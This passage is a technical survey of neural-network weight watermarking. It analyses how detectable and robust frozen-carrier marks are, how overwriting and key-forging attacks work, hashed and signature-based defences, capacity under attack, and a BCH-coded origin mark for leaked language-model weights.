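Independent random changes of about 0.4 standard deviations would cause an error rate of 16.8%. Changes of that size should flip fewer than one bit in 10,000 when S is 12, yet Tondi and colleagues misread 3 of 256 bits. Retraining must therefore move some carriers much further than others, or move carriers of the same bit together, so calculations that assume independent changes will underestimate the error rate. When Tondi and colleagues made the carriers larger, with S = 12 and C = 1.5, they read every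 bit correctly.

The task error of 4.4% came from freezing too many weights in these layers. The layer sizes show that each filter has only nine weights and works on a single channel. When the owner freezes 70% of such a layer, training can adjust fewer than three weights per filter on average. The ten passes of fine-tuning, which could also move the carriers, reduced the error to 0.4% and left every bit readable.

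In the first version of the work, Tondi and colleagues also marked DenseNet169, a much deeper network, which they trained to recognise either traffic signs or the CIFAR-10 photographs. Its weights were far smaller than XceptionNet's, and it needed spreading factors of 20 to 40 in most settings. The worst result again came without spreading, when retraining from photographs to traffic signs flipped 33.2% of the bits in a 256-bit mark. Further training on the same task sometimes caused more errors than retraining on a new one. For networks first trained on traffic signs and marked with 256 unspread bits, ten more passes on the same signs flipped 18.8% of the bits, while retraining on photographs flipped 10.2%.

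The marked DenseNets in that version had an error rate of about 14% on CIFAR-10, against 19.7% for the unmarked network, and Tondi and colleagues suggested that the frozen weights prevented overfitting. The benefit disappeared in the revision, where they trained with data augmentation, the usual practice of adding slightly altered copies of the pictures. The unmarked DenseNet then had an error rate of 4.7%, and the marked ones ranged from 4.3% to 5.0%.

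### Longer messages

The revision also used ResNet18, an image network with about 11 million weights. Tondi and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10, then retrained it for 200 passes on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs. The table gives the smallest spreading factor that left no errors and the result for the next smaller factor they tried, all at C = 1.

| Payload | Smallest S without errors | Next smaller S | Bits wrong there |
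| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 50 | 25 | 6 |
| 1,024 | 75 | 50 | 1 |
| 2,048 | 100 | 75 | 2 |
| 4,096 | 150 | 125 | 6 |
| 8,192 | 200 | 150 | 8 |
| 16,384 | 400 | 250 | 171 |

Spreading is an inefficient way to remove the last few errors. Going from S = 250 to S = 400 takes 60% more carriers, while an ideal error-correcting code would need only about 9% more bits to correct an error rate of 1%. Tondi and colleagues did not use such codes but mention them as a possible improvement.

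The unmarked ResNet18 had an error of 5.1% on CIFAR-10. Most of the marked versions came within half a point of that, including one with 16,384 bits and 6.6 million carriers, which is more than half of the network. One version with 1,024 bits had an error of 6.5%, although its carriers filled less than 7% of any layer. Since versions with far more carriers did better, the higher error probably came from an unlucky training run.

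The network with the largest mark showed the damage only after retraining on CIFAR-100, when its error was 29.4%, while the other networks with C = 1 had errors between 24.2% and 25.0%. A test on the original task alone can therefore miss some of the distortion that a customer would notice when adapting the model.

### Comparison with secret sums and dither modulation

Tondi and colleagues compared their method with Uchida's rule, which reads the message from the signs of secret sums, and with dither modulation, which reads it from the interleaved bands the sums fall in. They also tested a 2021 scheme by Liu, Weng and Zhu, which embeds the message in the largest weights of the first layer. All the networks were first trained on CIFAR-10.

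| Scheme | Payload | After fine-tuning | After CIFAR-100 | After traffic signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uchida's rule | 128 | 0% | 43.0% | 51.6% |
| | 256 | 5.1% | 44.1% | 55.1% |
| | 1,024 | 34.4% | 47.5% | 49.6% |
| Dither modulation | 128 | 28.1% | 50.0% | 47.2% |
| | 256 | 23.0% | 50.8% | 50.0% |
| | 1,024 | 30.8% | 50.7% | 50.2% |
| Largest weights | 128 or 256 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 1,024 | 0.3% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
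| Frozen carriers | 128 to 1,024 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After transfer to a new task, reading a fingerprint with either of the older projection schemes is little better than guessing, while the frozen carriers remain intact. This gap is so wide that the frozen carriers are almost certainly more robust on this test.

The fine-tuning results are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues, including Tondi and Barni, had earlier trained networks marked by dither modulation for 20 more passes without misreading a bit, but in this comparison ten passes made more than a fifth of the bits wrong. The networks also differed, with the older schemes tested on a DenseNet and the frozen carriers on a ResNet18. Fine-tuning raised the DenseNets' task error from about 7% to about 8% and left the ResNets' near 5%. It seems to have disturbed the DenseNets more, perhaps because of a high learning rate, and that disturbance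 would have damaged any mark in them.

The scheme that uses the largest weights was almost as robust for short messages, but at 4,096 bits, 26% of its bits were wrong before the network was modified. It was also easy to attack, because its carriers formed visible peaks at the edges of the weight histogram. Tondi and colleagues set every weight above 0.15 in the first layer to zero, then restored the network's performance with about a quarter of a pass through the training data. When they tried the same attack on frozen carriers, they had to remove so many weights that repairing the network took as much work as training from scratch.

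### How much the carriers give away

That attack looks for carriers one by one. A tester who only wants to know whether a model is marked can instead add up small differences across many weights.

Suppose a layer has n independent weights, and a share e of them are carriers with distribution g. The rest follow the ordinary distribution f. A weight picked at random then has the distribution

p(w) = (1 − e) f(w) + e g(w).

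The tester knows f exactly and wants to tell p from f. The average evidence per weight is the KL divergence of p from f. To first order in e it is zero, because any range of values that gains weights does so at the expense of another range. The first term that remains is proportional to e², and for all n weights together it is

evidence ≈ ½ n e² X, where X = ∫ (g − f)²/f dw.

The same result follows from counting. Carriers that are too large add a number of weights proportional to n × e to the outer part of the histogram. The count there also varies by chance, in proportion to √n. The ratio of the excess to this chance variation is therefore proportional to e√n, and the evidence grows as its square, e²n.

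If both distributions are Laplace and the carriers are c times too large, then X = (c − 1)²/(c(2 − c)). For c = 1.5 this is 1/3, and the evidence is n e²/6. The unit is the nat, and each nat multiplies the odds in favour of a mark by about 2.7. For a layer of a million weights:

| Share of carriers | Number of carriers | Evidence | How often the best test is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10,000 | 17 nats | 99.8% |
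| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.17 nats | 61% |

The last column assumes that half of the models have a mark, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. With a tenth as many carriers, the tester has a hundredth of the evidence, and a near-certain detection becomes little better than a guess.

Even at 1%, finding the carriers themselves is much harder. About 13 of the 10,000 carriers would be more than ten times as large as the average ordinary weight, but so would about 45 ordinary weights. An attacker who removed all 58 would do little damage to the message.

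To keep the evidence constant, the owner has to keep n × e² constant, so the number of carriers, n × e, can grow only with √n. In a model with seven billion weights, about 84,000 carriers would give the tester the same 0.17 nats as 1,000 carriers among a million. That is enough for a 128-bit fingerprint with about 650 carriers per bit. The owner has to spread the carriers over the whole model, because if it had 100 equal layers and all the carriers were in one of them, the evidence would be 100 times greater.

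The formula for X fails when c reaches 2, the largest strength Tondi and colleagues tried. At c = 2, the carriers put so many weights far out in the tails, where ordinary weights are very rare, that the evidence falls more slowly than e² as the owner uses fewer carriers.

The Laplace shape is also not quite the best one against this tester. The theorem minimises the divergence between carriers and ordinary weights, which matters to someone who already has the two groups apart. For a small share of carriers mixed in with the rest, the owner should minimise X. With carriers 1.5 times too large on average, the best choice is

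g(w) = f(w) × (½ + |w|/2λ),

which gives X = 1/4 and so reduces the evidence by a quarter.

### The measured distances are not small

Tondi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the carriers and the other weights of the same layer for three of their networks, all with C = 1. It was 0.066 for XceptionNet, 0.678 for ResNet18 and 0.082 for DenseNet. They describe the carriers as indistinguishable from the other weights. This is fair for XceptionNet and DenseNet if an attacker wants to pick out individual carriers, because with a divergence below 0.1 the attacker can tell very little from one weight's value about whether it is a carrier.

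It does not hold for a tester who examines a whole layer. The ResNet18 layer had about 51,200 carriers among 2.36 million weights. X is at least exp(D) − 1, where D is the divergence of the carriers from the ordinary weights, so a D of 0.678 makes X about 1 or more, and the evidence comes to several hundred nats. The same calculation gives about 50 nats for the XceptionNet layer and about 300 for the DenseNet one. These figures are rough, because the share of carriers is not small in two of the layers and a divergence estimated from a histogram depends on its bar width, but they are still far above what a tester would need.

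The carriers in the ResNet18 layer had a slightly smaller variance than the other weights, 0.00043 against 0.00049. If both groups were Laplace, that difference would produce a divergence of only about 0.002. Most of the 0.678 divergence must therefore come from the shape of the distribution, which suggests the trained weights in this layer are not close to Laplace.

A real tester does not know f exactly, which hides some of the evidence, but trained detectors have recognised older marks without that knowledge.

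### The square-root law of steganography

Researchers in steganography, which hides the existence of a message, call this limit the square-root law. Filler (2011), in *Imperfect Stegosystems*, traces the idea to a 1996 remark by Ross Anderson. Anderson reasoned that a censor who sees more material can better estimate its statistics, so the share of it that a sender can safely alter must fall, perhaps to zero.

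*Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) proves a simple version. An image consists of n independent pixels, each of which is 1 with probability p. Hiding a message of size m changes this probability to q for about m pixels. If m grows faster than √n, a censor who just counts the ones will detect the message almost every time when n is large. If m grows more slowly than √n, no test does much better than guessing when n is large. The proof of the second result uses the KL divergence as above. *Locally Square Distortion and Batch Steganographic Capacity*, also by Ker, starts from the premise that detectability within one object grows with the square of the number of changes.

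Real pixels depend on their neighbours. Filler, Ker and Fridrich extended the proof to some such cases in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009), where each element may depend on the one before it. Ker, Pevný and colleagues tested three hiding methods against four detectors on real photographs in *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) and found close agreement with the law. In one set of results that Filler reproduces, the payload that kept a detector's error rate constant grew as image size to the power 0.53 or 0.54.

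In *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography*, Vlasov (2019) repeated the experiment with newer methods on two collections of about 10,000 photographs each. The law still held, although √N × log N, where N is the number of pixels, may describe the newer hiding methods slightly better.

The square root law does not apply if the altered elements have exactly the same distribution as the rest. X is then zero, and the safe payload can grow in proportion to n. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) therefore warns against treating the law as universal, because the payload's growth depends on what the sender is assumed to know and be able to do. A sender who takes photographs cannot know their exact distribution. An owner who trains a network has more control, but training determines the distribution of the free weights, so the owner can only estimate it beforehand.

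Ker also reports that the secret key must grow at least in proportion to the message, or a tester who could try every key can do better than the law allows. An owner who generates thousands of positions from a short secret seed breaks this condition, but if the seed has 128 bits or more, nobody has the computing power to try every seed.

### Tests that look beyond single weights

The calculation above treats each weight as an independent draw, so it covers only tests on the histogram. A tester who looks at how weights relate to each other may be able to detect the fingerprint with far fewer carriers. For example, neighbouring weights in a trained image filter are often similar because the filter has learned a smooth pattern. A frozen carrier has a random value in a random place, so it may differ noticeably from its neighbours even if its size is ordinary.

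Freezing the carriers may leave another trace. Training adjusts each free weight until small changes to it no longer reduce the loss, but it never adjusts the carriers, so the loss may still slope noticeably as a carrier changes. An attacker with suitable training data could measure this slope for every weight and mark the weights with the steepest slopes as suspects. The test would be weaker for a network that fits its training data almost perfectly, since all the slopes are then small. The owner could also weaken the trace by unfreezing the carriers for a few final training passes, which the fine-tuning results suggest the message would survive. Tondi and colleagues leave attacks that analyse the importance of individual weights to future work.

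## Second marks, forged marks and capacity under attack

An attacker can undermine a mark without finding the weights that carry it. In overwriting, the attacker writes a second mark into the model, which may damage the owner's. In forging, the attacker leaves the weights unchanged and makes up a key under which the model appears to carry the attacker's own message.

### How a second mark disturbs the first

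Suppose the owner and the attacker both use secret sums over the same M weights, with unrelated random keys. The attacker writes T bits by adding one pattern per bit to the weights. Each pattern raises its own sum by an amount proportional to M, because all M products have the same sign. In each of the owner's sums, the products have random signs, so one pattern contributes only about √M, and all T patterns contribute about √(TM). If both marks shift their own sums by the same distance, the attacker's mark disturbs each of the owner's sums by about √(T/M) times that distance.

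For 256 bits in 10,000 weights, the ratio is 0.16, and an equally strong second mark almost never flips one of the owner's bits. An attacker's mark six times as strong flips about 15% of them, and one sixty times as strong flips 46%.

An attacker who adds a second mark gains little if both marks remain readable. Yao, Song and Jin (2025) point out in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* that the owner can produce a version of the model with only the original mark, while the attacker has no version with only the second. The second mark doesn't interfere with tracing a leak as long as the owner can still read the first.

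### Solving for a key

Forging is easy if the forger can choose any multipliers. Suppose a model has two carrier weights, 0.03 and −0.02. To read a 1, the forger needs multipliers a and b that make 0.03a − 0.02b positive, and a = 2, b = 1 gives 0.04. To read a 0, the forger can use a = 1, b = 2, which gives −0.01. Each further bit gets its own pair of multipliers, so these two weights can appear to hold a message of any length. Cover's limit of two bits per weight doesn't prevent this, because it applies when the key is fixed and the weights have to adapt to it.

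A forger can draw the multipliers at random and reverse both signs whenever a pair gives the wrong bit. The forged key then looks about as random as a real one. Checking the size of each sum as well as its sign would not expose the forger. Yang, Gu and colleagues (2023) observe in *FedSOV* that each sum gives one equation with as many unknowns as there are weights, so infinitely many rows of multipliers produce any value the forger wants.

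In *[Extended version] Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, Fan, Ng and Chan (2019) forged 256-bit messages in a network marked with Uchida's method. They froze the weights and trained the key. This took about 50 seconds, or 2.5% of the time needed to train the network, and required no training data. Every forged bit read correctly, even after they fine-tuned the network for two other image tasks.

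Fan and colleagues also argued that forging is always possible when the model works equally well with any key. They proposed layers that work properly only with the right key, which they call a passport. *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* (2023) describes a way to forge passports too.

### A message computed from its own key

An owner chooses a key before marking the model, while a forger has to search for a key that fits an existing model. *ROSE* (2022) binds the key in a way that makes the forger's search very hard. It gives a proof a higher value the less likely a random key is to score at least as well, and the work of forging a key grows exponentially with that value.

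Yao and colleagues built their scheme, NeuralMark, on a hash function. This turns any input into a string of fixed length, and even a tiny change to the input gives a completely different string. The owner marks a model in four steps:

1. Draw a table K of random multipliers.
2. Compute the message b = H(K), where H is the standard hash function SHAKE-256.
3. Lay out a layer's weights in a row, write b under them over and over, and keep only the weights above a 1. Repeat this on the weights that remain. Four rounds leave about one sixteenth of the layer.
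4. Average the remaining weights in groups and train the network until K's sums over these averages spell b, using the same kind of training term as Uchida's method.

To check a claim, a judge recomputes b from K, selects the weights and reads the sums. The version Yao and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2026 uses 256 bits and requires at least 88.29% of them, or 227 bits, to match.

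A forger could pick a message, select the weights it points to, and solve for a table K that reads the message from those weights, as in the two-weight example. But K would also have to hash to the chosen message, and nobody knows a practical way to find a suitable input that produces a given SHAKE-256 output. Adjusting K gradually doesn't help, because every adjustment changes the message and the selection of weights.

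The forger can also try random tables. If each bit matches with probability one half, the chance of success per attempt is

[C(256,0) + C(256,1) + … + C(256,29)] / 2²⁵⁶ < 1/2¹²⁸.

At a trillion attempts per second, the search would take more than a billion times the age of the universe on average.

Hashing the key does not prevent forgery if the owner may choose the weights freely. In an example from Yao and colleagues, the forger uses an identity matrix as the key, so that each sum is a single weight. The forger hashes this matrix, then picks 256 weights whose signs match the hash. If the hash determines which weights are used, the forger can no longer pick them to match.

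Their proof assumes that the readings are independent of the hash, but the hash determines which weights the judge reads. A forger might be able to design a table whose readings tend to follow the hash. The judge could prevent this by accepting only tables that a fixed program generates from a short random seed.

### Overwriting and forging the hashed mark

A second mark in this scheme has its own hash and selects different weights. With the message 1010, the owner keeps eight of 16 weights after one round and four after two. An attacker with the message 0110 keeps the same number of weights each round, but the two selections share four weights after the first round and none after the second. For long random messages, the attacker's selection includes about half of the owner's weights after one round and about one in 16 after four.

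Yao and colleagues marked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. An attacker then retrained it for CIFAR-10 while adding a second mark. The attacker could increase λ, the emphasis that training places on the second mark, or raise the learning rate, which makes all the weights move further. The table shows the share of the owner's bits that were misread, with two older methods for comparison.

| λ | Learning rate | Accuracy, hashed mark | Errors, hashed mark | Errors, Uchida's rule | Errors, largest weights |
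| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 93.7% | 0% | 0% | 51.2% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 93.5% | 0% | 5.5% | 45.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 93.1% | 0% | 46.1% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 0.005 | 91.8% | 0.4% | 27.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 91.6% | 7.8% | 37.9% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 75.2% | 49.2% | 52.7% | 46.9% |

A stronger second mark had no effect on the hashed one, as expected if the two barely overlap. But raising the learning rate to 0.01 flipped 20 of the 256 bits, within the judge's limit of 29, and lowered the model's accuracy by two points. Yao and colleagues tried no rate between 0.01 and 0.1, so an attacker might exceed the limit while losing a few points of accuracy. With eight rounds of selection instead of four, the attack at 0.01 flipped 26 bits, probably because each average then covers fewer weights.

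The attacker in these tests added only one mark. Fifty marks with different keys would together reach about 96% of the owner's weights, and it would be useful to test how well the hashed mark survives that.

The forging test was much weaker. Yao and colleagues checked ten random marks against each of two networks and found average matches of 48.6% and 49.4%, about what guessing gives. They ran the same test on the scheme that uses the largest weights and concluded that it also resists forging. But *Effective Ambiguity Attack* reports a successful attack on that scheme that lowers accuracy by only 0.61%, though the attack replaces part of the network and so is not strictly forging. The claim that the hashed mark resists forging therefore depends on the hash function.

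The mark had little effect on performance. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 76.3% with it and 76.2% without it, and messages of up to 2,048 bits were read back in full. In two small language models, the score for generated text rose by 0.2 points for GPT-2 small and fell by 1.0 for GPT-2 medium.

The owner cannot choose the message, because the hash produces it. To tell recipients apart, the owner can add each recipient's name to the hash input, which gives every copy a different mark. To read the mark in a leaked copy, the owner must then try each recipient's key until one matches.

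### What it costs to show a key

In a dispute, the simplest way for the owner to prove to others that the mark is there is to hand over the key, but anyone who sees the key can then find and scramble the carriers. *Knowledge-Free Black-Box Watermark and Ownership Proof for Image Classification Neural Networks* (2022) warns that evidence from one proof can help an opponent defeat the next. If all recipients' copies use the same carriers and multipliers, showing the key in one case exposes every other copy. Using a separate key for each recipient limits the damage to one recipient's mark.

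Timestamps deal with forging. Before releasing the model, the owner publishes a commitment, which is a kind of sealed record: it reveals nothing about the key, but the owner cannot change the key afterwards. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, argue that a forger can never have the earlier timestamp, because forging requires the finished model. A commitment also protects recipients. Without one, an owner with a leaked file could solve for a key that points to any customer. (It doesn't stop an owner from leaking a customer's copy and blaming the customer.)

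An early timestamp does not rule out a false claim against an independent model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues studied schemes that test a model's answers to secret inputs. A dishonest claimant can commit in advance to inputs that fool most networks in the same way, then use them to claim models trained later. The attack worked against every scheme they evaluated and against Amazon's commercial image-recognition service.

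A similar trick would work on weights if the key could add a constant to each sum, because a large enough constant would produce the chosen bit for any network. Wang and Kerschbaum, in *RIGA* (2019), therefore require that no valid key extract a predictable message from every network. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) recommends that the parties fix the whole test before anyone sees the suspect model. It also recommends that, if several claims pass, the auditor report an inconclusive result, even if one timestamp is earlier, and consult training records and licences.

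Digital signatures are another defense against forgery. In FedSOV, which Yang and colleagues designed for models that several parties train together, the message is a hash of the parties' public keys, and the positions and multipliers are public and fixed. To claim the model, a party signs a random text with its private key, without revealing the key. Signing takes about 11 milliseconds.

But publishing the multipliers shows everyone where the mark is. To test whether an attacker could remove it, Yang and colleagues added random noise to the marked weights. The marks failed only after the noise had lowered accuracy by at least 14 points, and they concluded that a targeted attack would ruin the model. Their test didn't use the multipliers, though. An attacker who uses them can push each sum across zero with a much smaller change to the weights.

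A zero-knowledge proof lets the owner avoid publishing the key, because it proves that a calculation on secret numbers gives a stated result without revealing the numbers. *ZKROWNN* (Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2023) does this for a 32-bit mark that the owner reads from a network's internal responses to secret inputs. For a network of about 670,000 weights, thousands of times smaller than a language model, producing the proof took 45 seconds and checking it took 29 milliseconds. The proof was 127 bytes long, but the checker also needed a 16-megabyte file.

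Sheybani and colleagues assume that the prover follows the rules. This matters because the proof shows only that the prover knows some key that reads the mark, and a forger knows one too. To rule out a forger, the owner would have to prove that the key is the one in an earlier, timestamped commitment.

### How much information survives

All these replies assume that the owner can still read enough of the mark. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Information Capacity of Neural Network Watermarks*, define capacity by what an attacker cannot destroy without paying for it in performance. (They are a different group from the one that developed dither modulation.) Their definition is

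C(δ, L) = min over θ of [max over p of I(m; m̂)].

Here L is the length of the message m, and m̂ is what the judge reads after the attack. I(m; m̂) is the mutual information, the number of bits that the reading reveals about the message. The owner chooses p, which says how often each message occurs, to make this as large as possible. The attacker chooses the change θ to the weights to make it as small as possible, but may lower the model's performance by at most δ. (Some changes, such as reordering neurons, cost no performance at all, so the definition is useful only if the owner can undo them before reading.)

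Nobody can compute this minimum directly, so Li, Zhao and colleagues work from the bit error rate e. Consider one message bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Before reading it, the judge lacks one bit of information. Afterwards the judge has a value that is wrong with probability e, and the remaining uncertainty is

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

The reading has therefore supplied 1 − H(e) bits. With L independent bits, the total is

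L × (1 − H(e)).

| Error rate | H(e) | Information in 256 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 256 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 136 |
| 20% | 0.722 | 71 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |

Counting the likely error patterns gives the same answer. With 10% errors, about 26 of the 256 bits are wrong, and there are roughly 2¹²⁰ likely patterns of errors. The owner needs about 120 bits to tell these patterns apart, which leaves about 136 for the message. Only an ideal error-correcting code reaches this limit, and practical codes fall somewhat short.

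Li, Zhao and colleagues present the formula as an upper bound on capacity that is exact when the bits are independent. The bound can fail when errors are correlated. Suppose an attack flips all 256 bits one time in ten and otherwise changes nothing. The error rate is 10%, but one spare bit shows whether the message was flipped, so the other 255 can still be recovered. The bound is reasonable only if the attacker can cause errors independently across bits, which someone with the key can probably do.

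An attacker who chooses which bits to flip can do more harm than the formula suggests. For a 256-bit message with 25% errors, the formula gives a capacity of 48 bits. But if the attacker can flip any 64 bits, the Plotkin bound, a limit on error-correcting codes, implies that the owner cannot guarantee recovering even 7 bits.

### How long the message should be

A longer message leaves room for error correction but costs more performance to embed. Suppose the identity itself has J bits, and the owner wants to recognise every altered copy that performs at most Δ worse than the unmarked model. Let F(L) be the performance lost by marking with L bits, and A(L) the further loss an attacker must accept to reduce the capacity to J. Li, Zhao and colleagues' theorem says that the shortest safe message is the smallest L for which

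F(L) + A(L) ≥ Δ.

If the sum is smaller than Δ, an attacker can make the identity unreadable and still have a model that the owner considers worth protecting. Bits beyond this length only add to the burden of marking.

They applied the theorem to a 1,024-bit identity, which they chose to suit a standard digital signature, using a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives their results for Uchida's rule, with accuracy losses in percentage points. The last column comes from setting L × (1 − H(e)) equal to 1,024.

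| Range to protect Δ | Shortest message | Cost of marking | Left for the attacker | Tolerable error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,600 bits | 0.30 | 0.70 | 7% |
| 2 | 2,100 bits | 0.33 | 1.67 | 11% |
| 3 | 3,600 bits | 0.42 | 2.59 | 20% |

Tracing a leak requires a much shorter fingerprint. At an error rate of 20%, a 128-bit fingerprint would need about 460 message bits with an ideal code. But the attacks might cause a different error rate at that length, so an owner would have to measure it again.

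### Measuring capacity with an attacker who has the key

Li, Zhao and colleagues estimated A(L) by attacking marked models step by step. After each step they recorded the lost accuracy and the bit error rate, then put the error rate into the formula. They ran each test five times, with messages of 256 to 2,048 bits.

One study compared fine-tuning and pruning with an attack called adversarial overwriting. The attacker has the owner's key and trains the model to give a new random message under it, while also training on 10% of the original data to preserve accuracy. About half of the new bits differ from the old ones, so a complete attack brings the error rate to about 50%. An ordinary overwriter uses a different key, so the second mark disturbs the sums used to read the owner's bits only by accident.

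In the curves, capacity falls as the permitted loss of accuracy grows, and the curves for longer messages start higher. The attack with the key generally gave the lowest curves. Dither modulation did especially badly because small changes to the weights erased the message with almost no loss of accuracy, which fits the narrow bands in which the scheme stores its bits. Withstanding attacks that lowered accuracy by up to one point took a message of about 3,900 bits, and for two points even the longest message, 8,192 bits, was not clearly enough.

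The estimates are upper bounds because the definition covers every possible attack and the experiment covers only a few. A better attack would cause more errors for the same loss of accuracy, so less information would survive. When Li, Zhao and colleagues gave the attacker 20% and then 30% of the training data, the estimated capacity fell for all six schemes they studied. An owner who relies on estimates from a weak attack will therefore choose a message that is too short. But a thief without the key would probably do less damage than these curves suggest.

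### Reading the same mark a hundred times

Li, Zhao and colleagues also tried to recover more of the message without changing how the owner writes it. They reasoned that an attacker stops as soon as the mark becomes unreadable, to avoid damaging the model further. The attacked model should then lie just outside the region where the mark reads correctly, and many models with slightly different weights should lie inside it. The judge therefore adds small random changes to the weights many times, reads the message each time, and takes a majority vote on each bit.

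For marks in a model's outputs, the judge cannot change the weights, so another version changes the key instead. It first finds changes to the key that affect the mark's training loss in the same way as random changes to the weights, then trains a small network to generate more of them. With 100 readings per bit, the shortest safe messages for Uchida's rule fell from 1,600 to 1,350 bits, from 2,100 to 1,600, and from 3,600 to 1,800.

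It is unclear why voting would help here, because random changes to the key push a sum up as often as down. If a sum is −0.1 when it should be positive, more than half of the changed sums will still be negative, so the vote gives the same wrong bit as a single reading. The improvement may come from the network that generates the changes. Its training examples depend on the marked model and the true message, so it could have learned to favour that message, as RIGA's decoder may do.

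The smaller accuracy losses reported for repeated reading are also doubtful. Marking with 1,600 bits lowers accuracy by 0.296 points in the table for single readings and by 0.199 in the table for repeated ones, although this version of repeated reading does not change how the owner marks the model.

Voting did not protect against the other attacks in this section either. When Yao and colleagues tested a voting-based method, they forged a key that extracted every bit of a made-up message. Overwriting with λ = 1,000 made 41% of the owner's bits wrong, compared with 46% for Uchida's rule without voting.

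## A record of origin added to a finished language model

A company may run one language model on hundreds of servers. If each server's copy has a different mark, the mark can show where a leaked copy came from. The company can't retrain the model for each server, so it has to add the mark to the finished weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a 128-bit mark that records the exact time and the origin of the weights, such as a data centre or server. An Nvidia A100 processor computes the mark in 0.1 seconds once the weights and some sample data are in memory, so a server could get a new one every time it loads the model.

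### From a record to a pattern of small changes

Brown and colleagues marked a single layer and assumed that other layers would behave similarly. The owner writes the record in five steps:

1. Add 319 zeros to the 128 bits, which makes 447.
2. Apply an error-correcting code, which adds 64 check bits and makes 511.
3. Add another 129 zeros, which makes 640.
4. Pick R weights of the layer at random, and give each of the 640 bits its own random row of R multipliers, each +1 or −1.
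5. For every bit that is 1, add γ times its row to the chosen weights. For every bit that is 0, subtract γ times its row.

The strength is γ = 6σ/√R, where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights. The owner reads each bit from the sign of its secret sum, and the code then corrects misread bits.

Brown and colleagues included a further step to protect the mark from fine-tuning. The owner measures how the model's loss on 2,048 tokens (word fragments) changes with each chosen weight, and removes the part of the pattern that points in the direction of steepest change. To a first approximation, the mark then has no effect on the loss for those tokens. The step probably gives little protection, because it constrains the pattern in only one of R directions, and fine-tuning along that direction can still shift the sums of individual bits.

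They then fine-tuned the marked model on 1.2 million tokens of Magpie, a set of instructions and answers, at learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001. Fewer than 3% of the bits were wrong before error correction, and the decoder recovered the whole record. They did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark or report benchmark scores for the marked model.

### How a BCH code repairs errors

The error-correcting code is a BCH code, a type that Bose, Chaudhuri and Hocquenghem invented around 1960. In *BCH Codes*, Han works through a small example with 15-bit codewords, each made of 5 message bits and 10 check bits. The code in this example can correct any three errors in a codeword.

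Each position in the codeword has a power of a number α as its label, from α⁰ for position 0 to α¹⁴ for position 14. The labels belong to a system of 16 numbers, each written as four bits. Adding two of these numbers gives a 1 wherever their bits differ and a 0 elsewhere, so any number added to itself gives zero. The encoder chooses the check bits so that the labels of all the positions holding a 1 add up to zero, the cubes of those labels add up to zero, and their fifth powers add up to zero.

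Suppose the reader receives a codeword with errors at positions 2 and 7. The correct codeword would contribute zero to every total, so the totals depend only on the errors. The labels add up to

α² + α⁷ = 0100 + 1011 = 1111 = α¹².

The cubes add up to α⁶ + α²¹. Powers of α repeat after 15 steps, so α²¹ equals α⁶ and the total is zero.

The reader knows these totals but not the positions. If there are two errors, with labels X and Y, then X + Y = α¹² and X³ + Y³ = 0, which in this arithmetic gives XY = (X + Y)² = α²⁴ = α⁹. Only the labels α² and α⁷ have that sum and product, so the reader flips bits 2 and 7. The total of the fifth powers helps show whether there were two errors or three.

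A 511-bit code works the same way with nine-bit labels, and at first each additional error it can repair requires nine more check bits. Han's table of standard codes lists one with 448 message bits that repairs seven errors and one with 439 that repairs eight, but none with 447, the number that Brown and colleagues give. The broader definition in Error Correction Zoo's *Binary BCH code* does allow one, made up of the codewords with an even number of ones from the code with 448 message bits. This restriction uses up one message bit, and the code still repairs only seven errors.

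Seven errors are 1.4% of 511 bits, and an error rate of 3% would produce about 15 errors. If each bit were independently wrong with probability 3%, there would be seven or fewer errors only 1.4% of the time. The reported limit of 3% therefore does not explain why the decoder recovered the whole record. Either the actual error rates were well below 3%, or the decoder used the zeros added in the first step. If the positions of those zeros are known, the decoder can correct them without using the code, so only errors in the other 192 bits matter. At an error rate of 3%, it would then succeed about 78% of the time.

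Han's table also lists a much better code for this purpose. It has 130 message bits, just enough for the record, and corrects 55 errors in 511 bits, or 10.8%. Switching to it would not require any more changes to the weights.

The added zeros do help against false readings. When the reader decodes 511 random bits, as from an unmarked model, the bits are close enough to a codeword for the decoder to return a message about once in 10,500 attempts. That message would almost certainly not have zeros in all 319 places, so the reader could reject it.

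### Whether the strength is enough

With γ = 6σ/√R, the mark can be strong or unreadable, depending on how many weights carry each bit. Brown and colleagues write that they spread the code bits across randomly chosen weights, which could mean that each bit gets its own share of the R weights. Each bit would then have R/511 weights, and the mark would shift the bit's sum by only 6/√511, or 0.27, standard deviations of the original weights' contribution. A blind reader would get about 40% of the bits wrong, far too many for the code to correct.

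According to the paper's appendix, each of the R weights carries all 640 bits, so each bit is spread across all R weights. A bit's pattern shifts the sum used to read it by γR = 6σ√R, and the original weights add random noise with a standard deviation of σ√R. The sum is therefore six standard deviations from zero, and noise flips its sign about once in a billion readings. The appendix's reading formula uses only the suspect model's weights and the key, so the owner can decode the bits without the original model (blind decoding).

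The other 639 bits also add noise to each sum, about 6σ√639 or 152σ in total, because random rows are not quite unrelated to each other. This noise hardly matters if R is in the millions, but it can outweigh everything else if R is small. Brown and colleagues do not state R, so the table shows what their formula gives for several values of R, before any fine-tuning.

| Carriers R | Distance of a sum from zero, in standard deviations | Bits misread | Typical change to a carrier |
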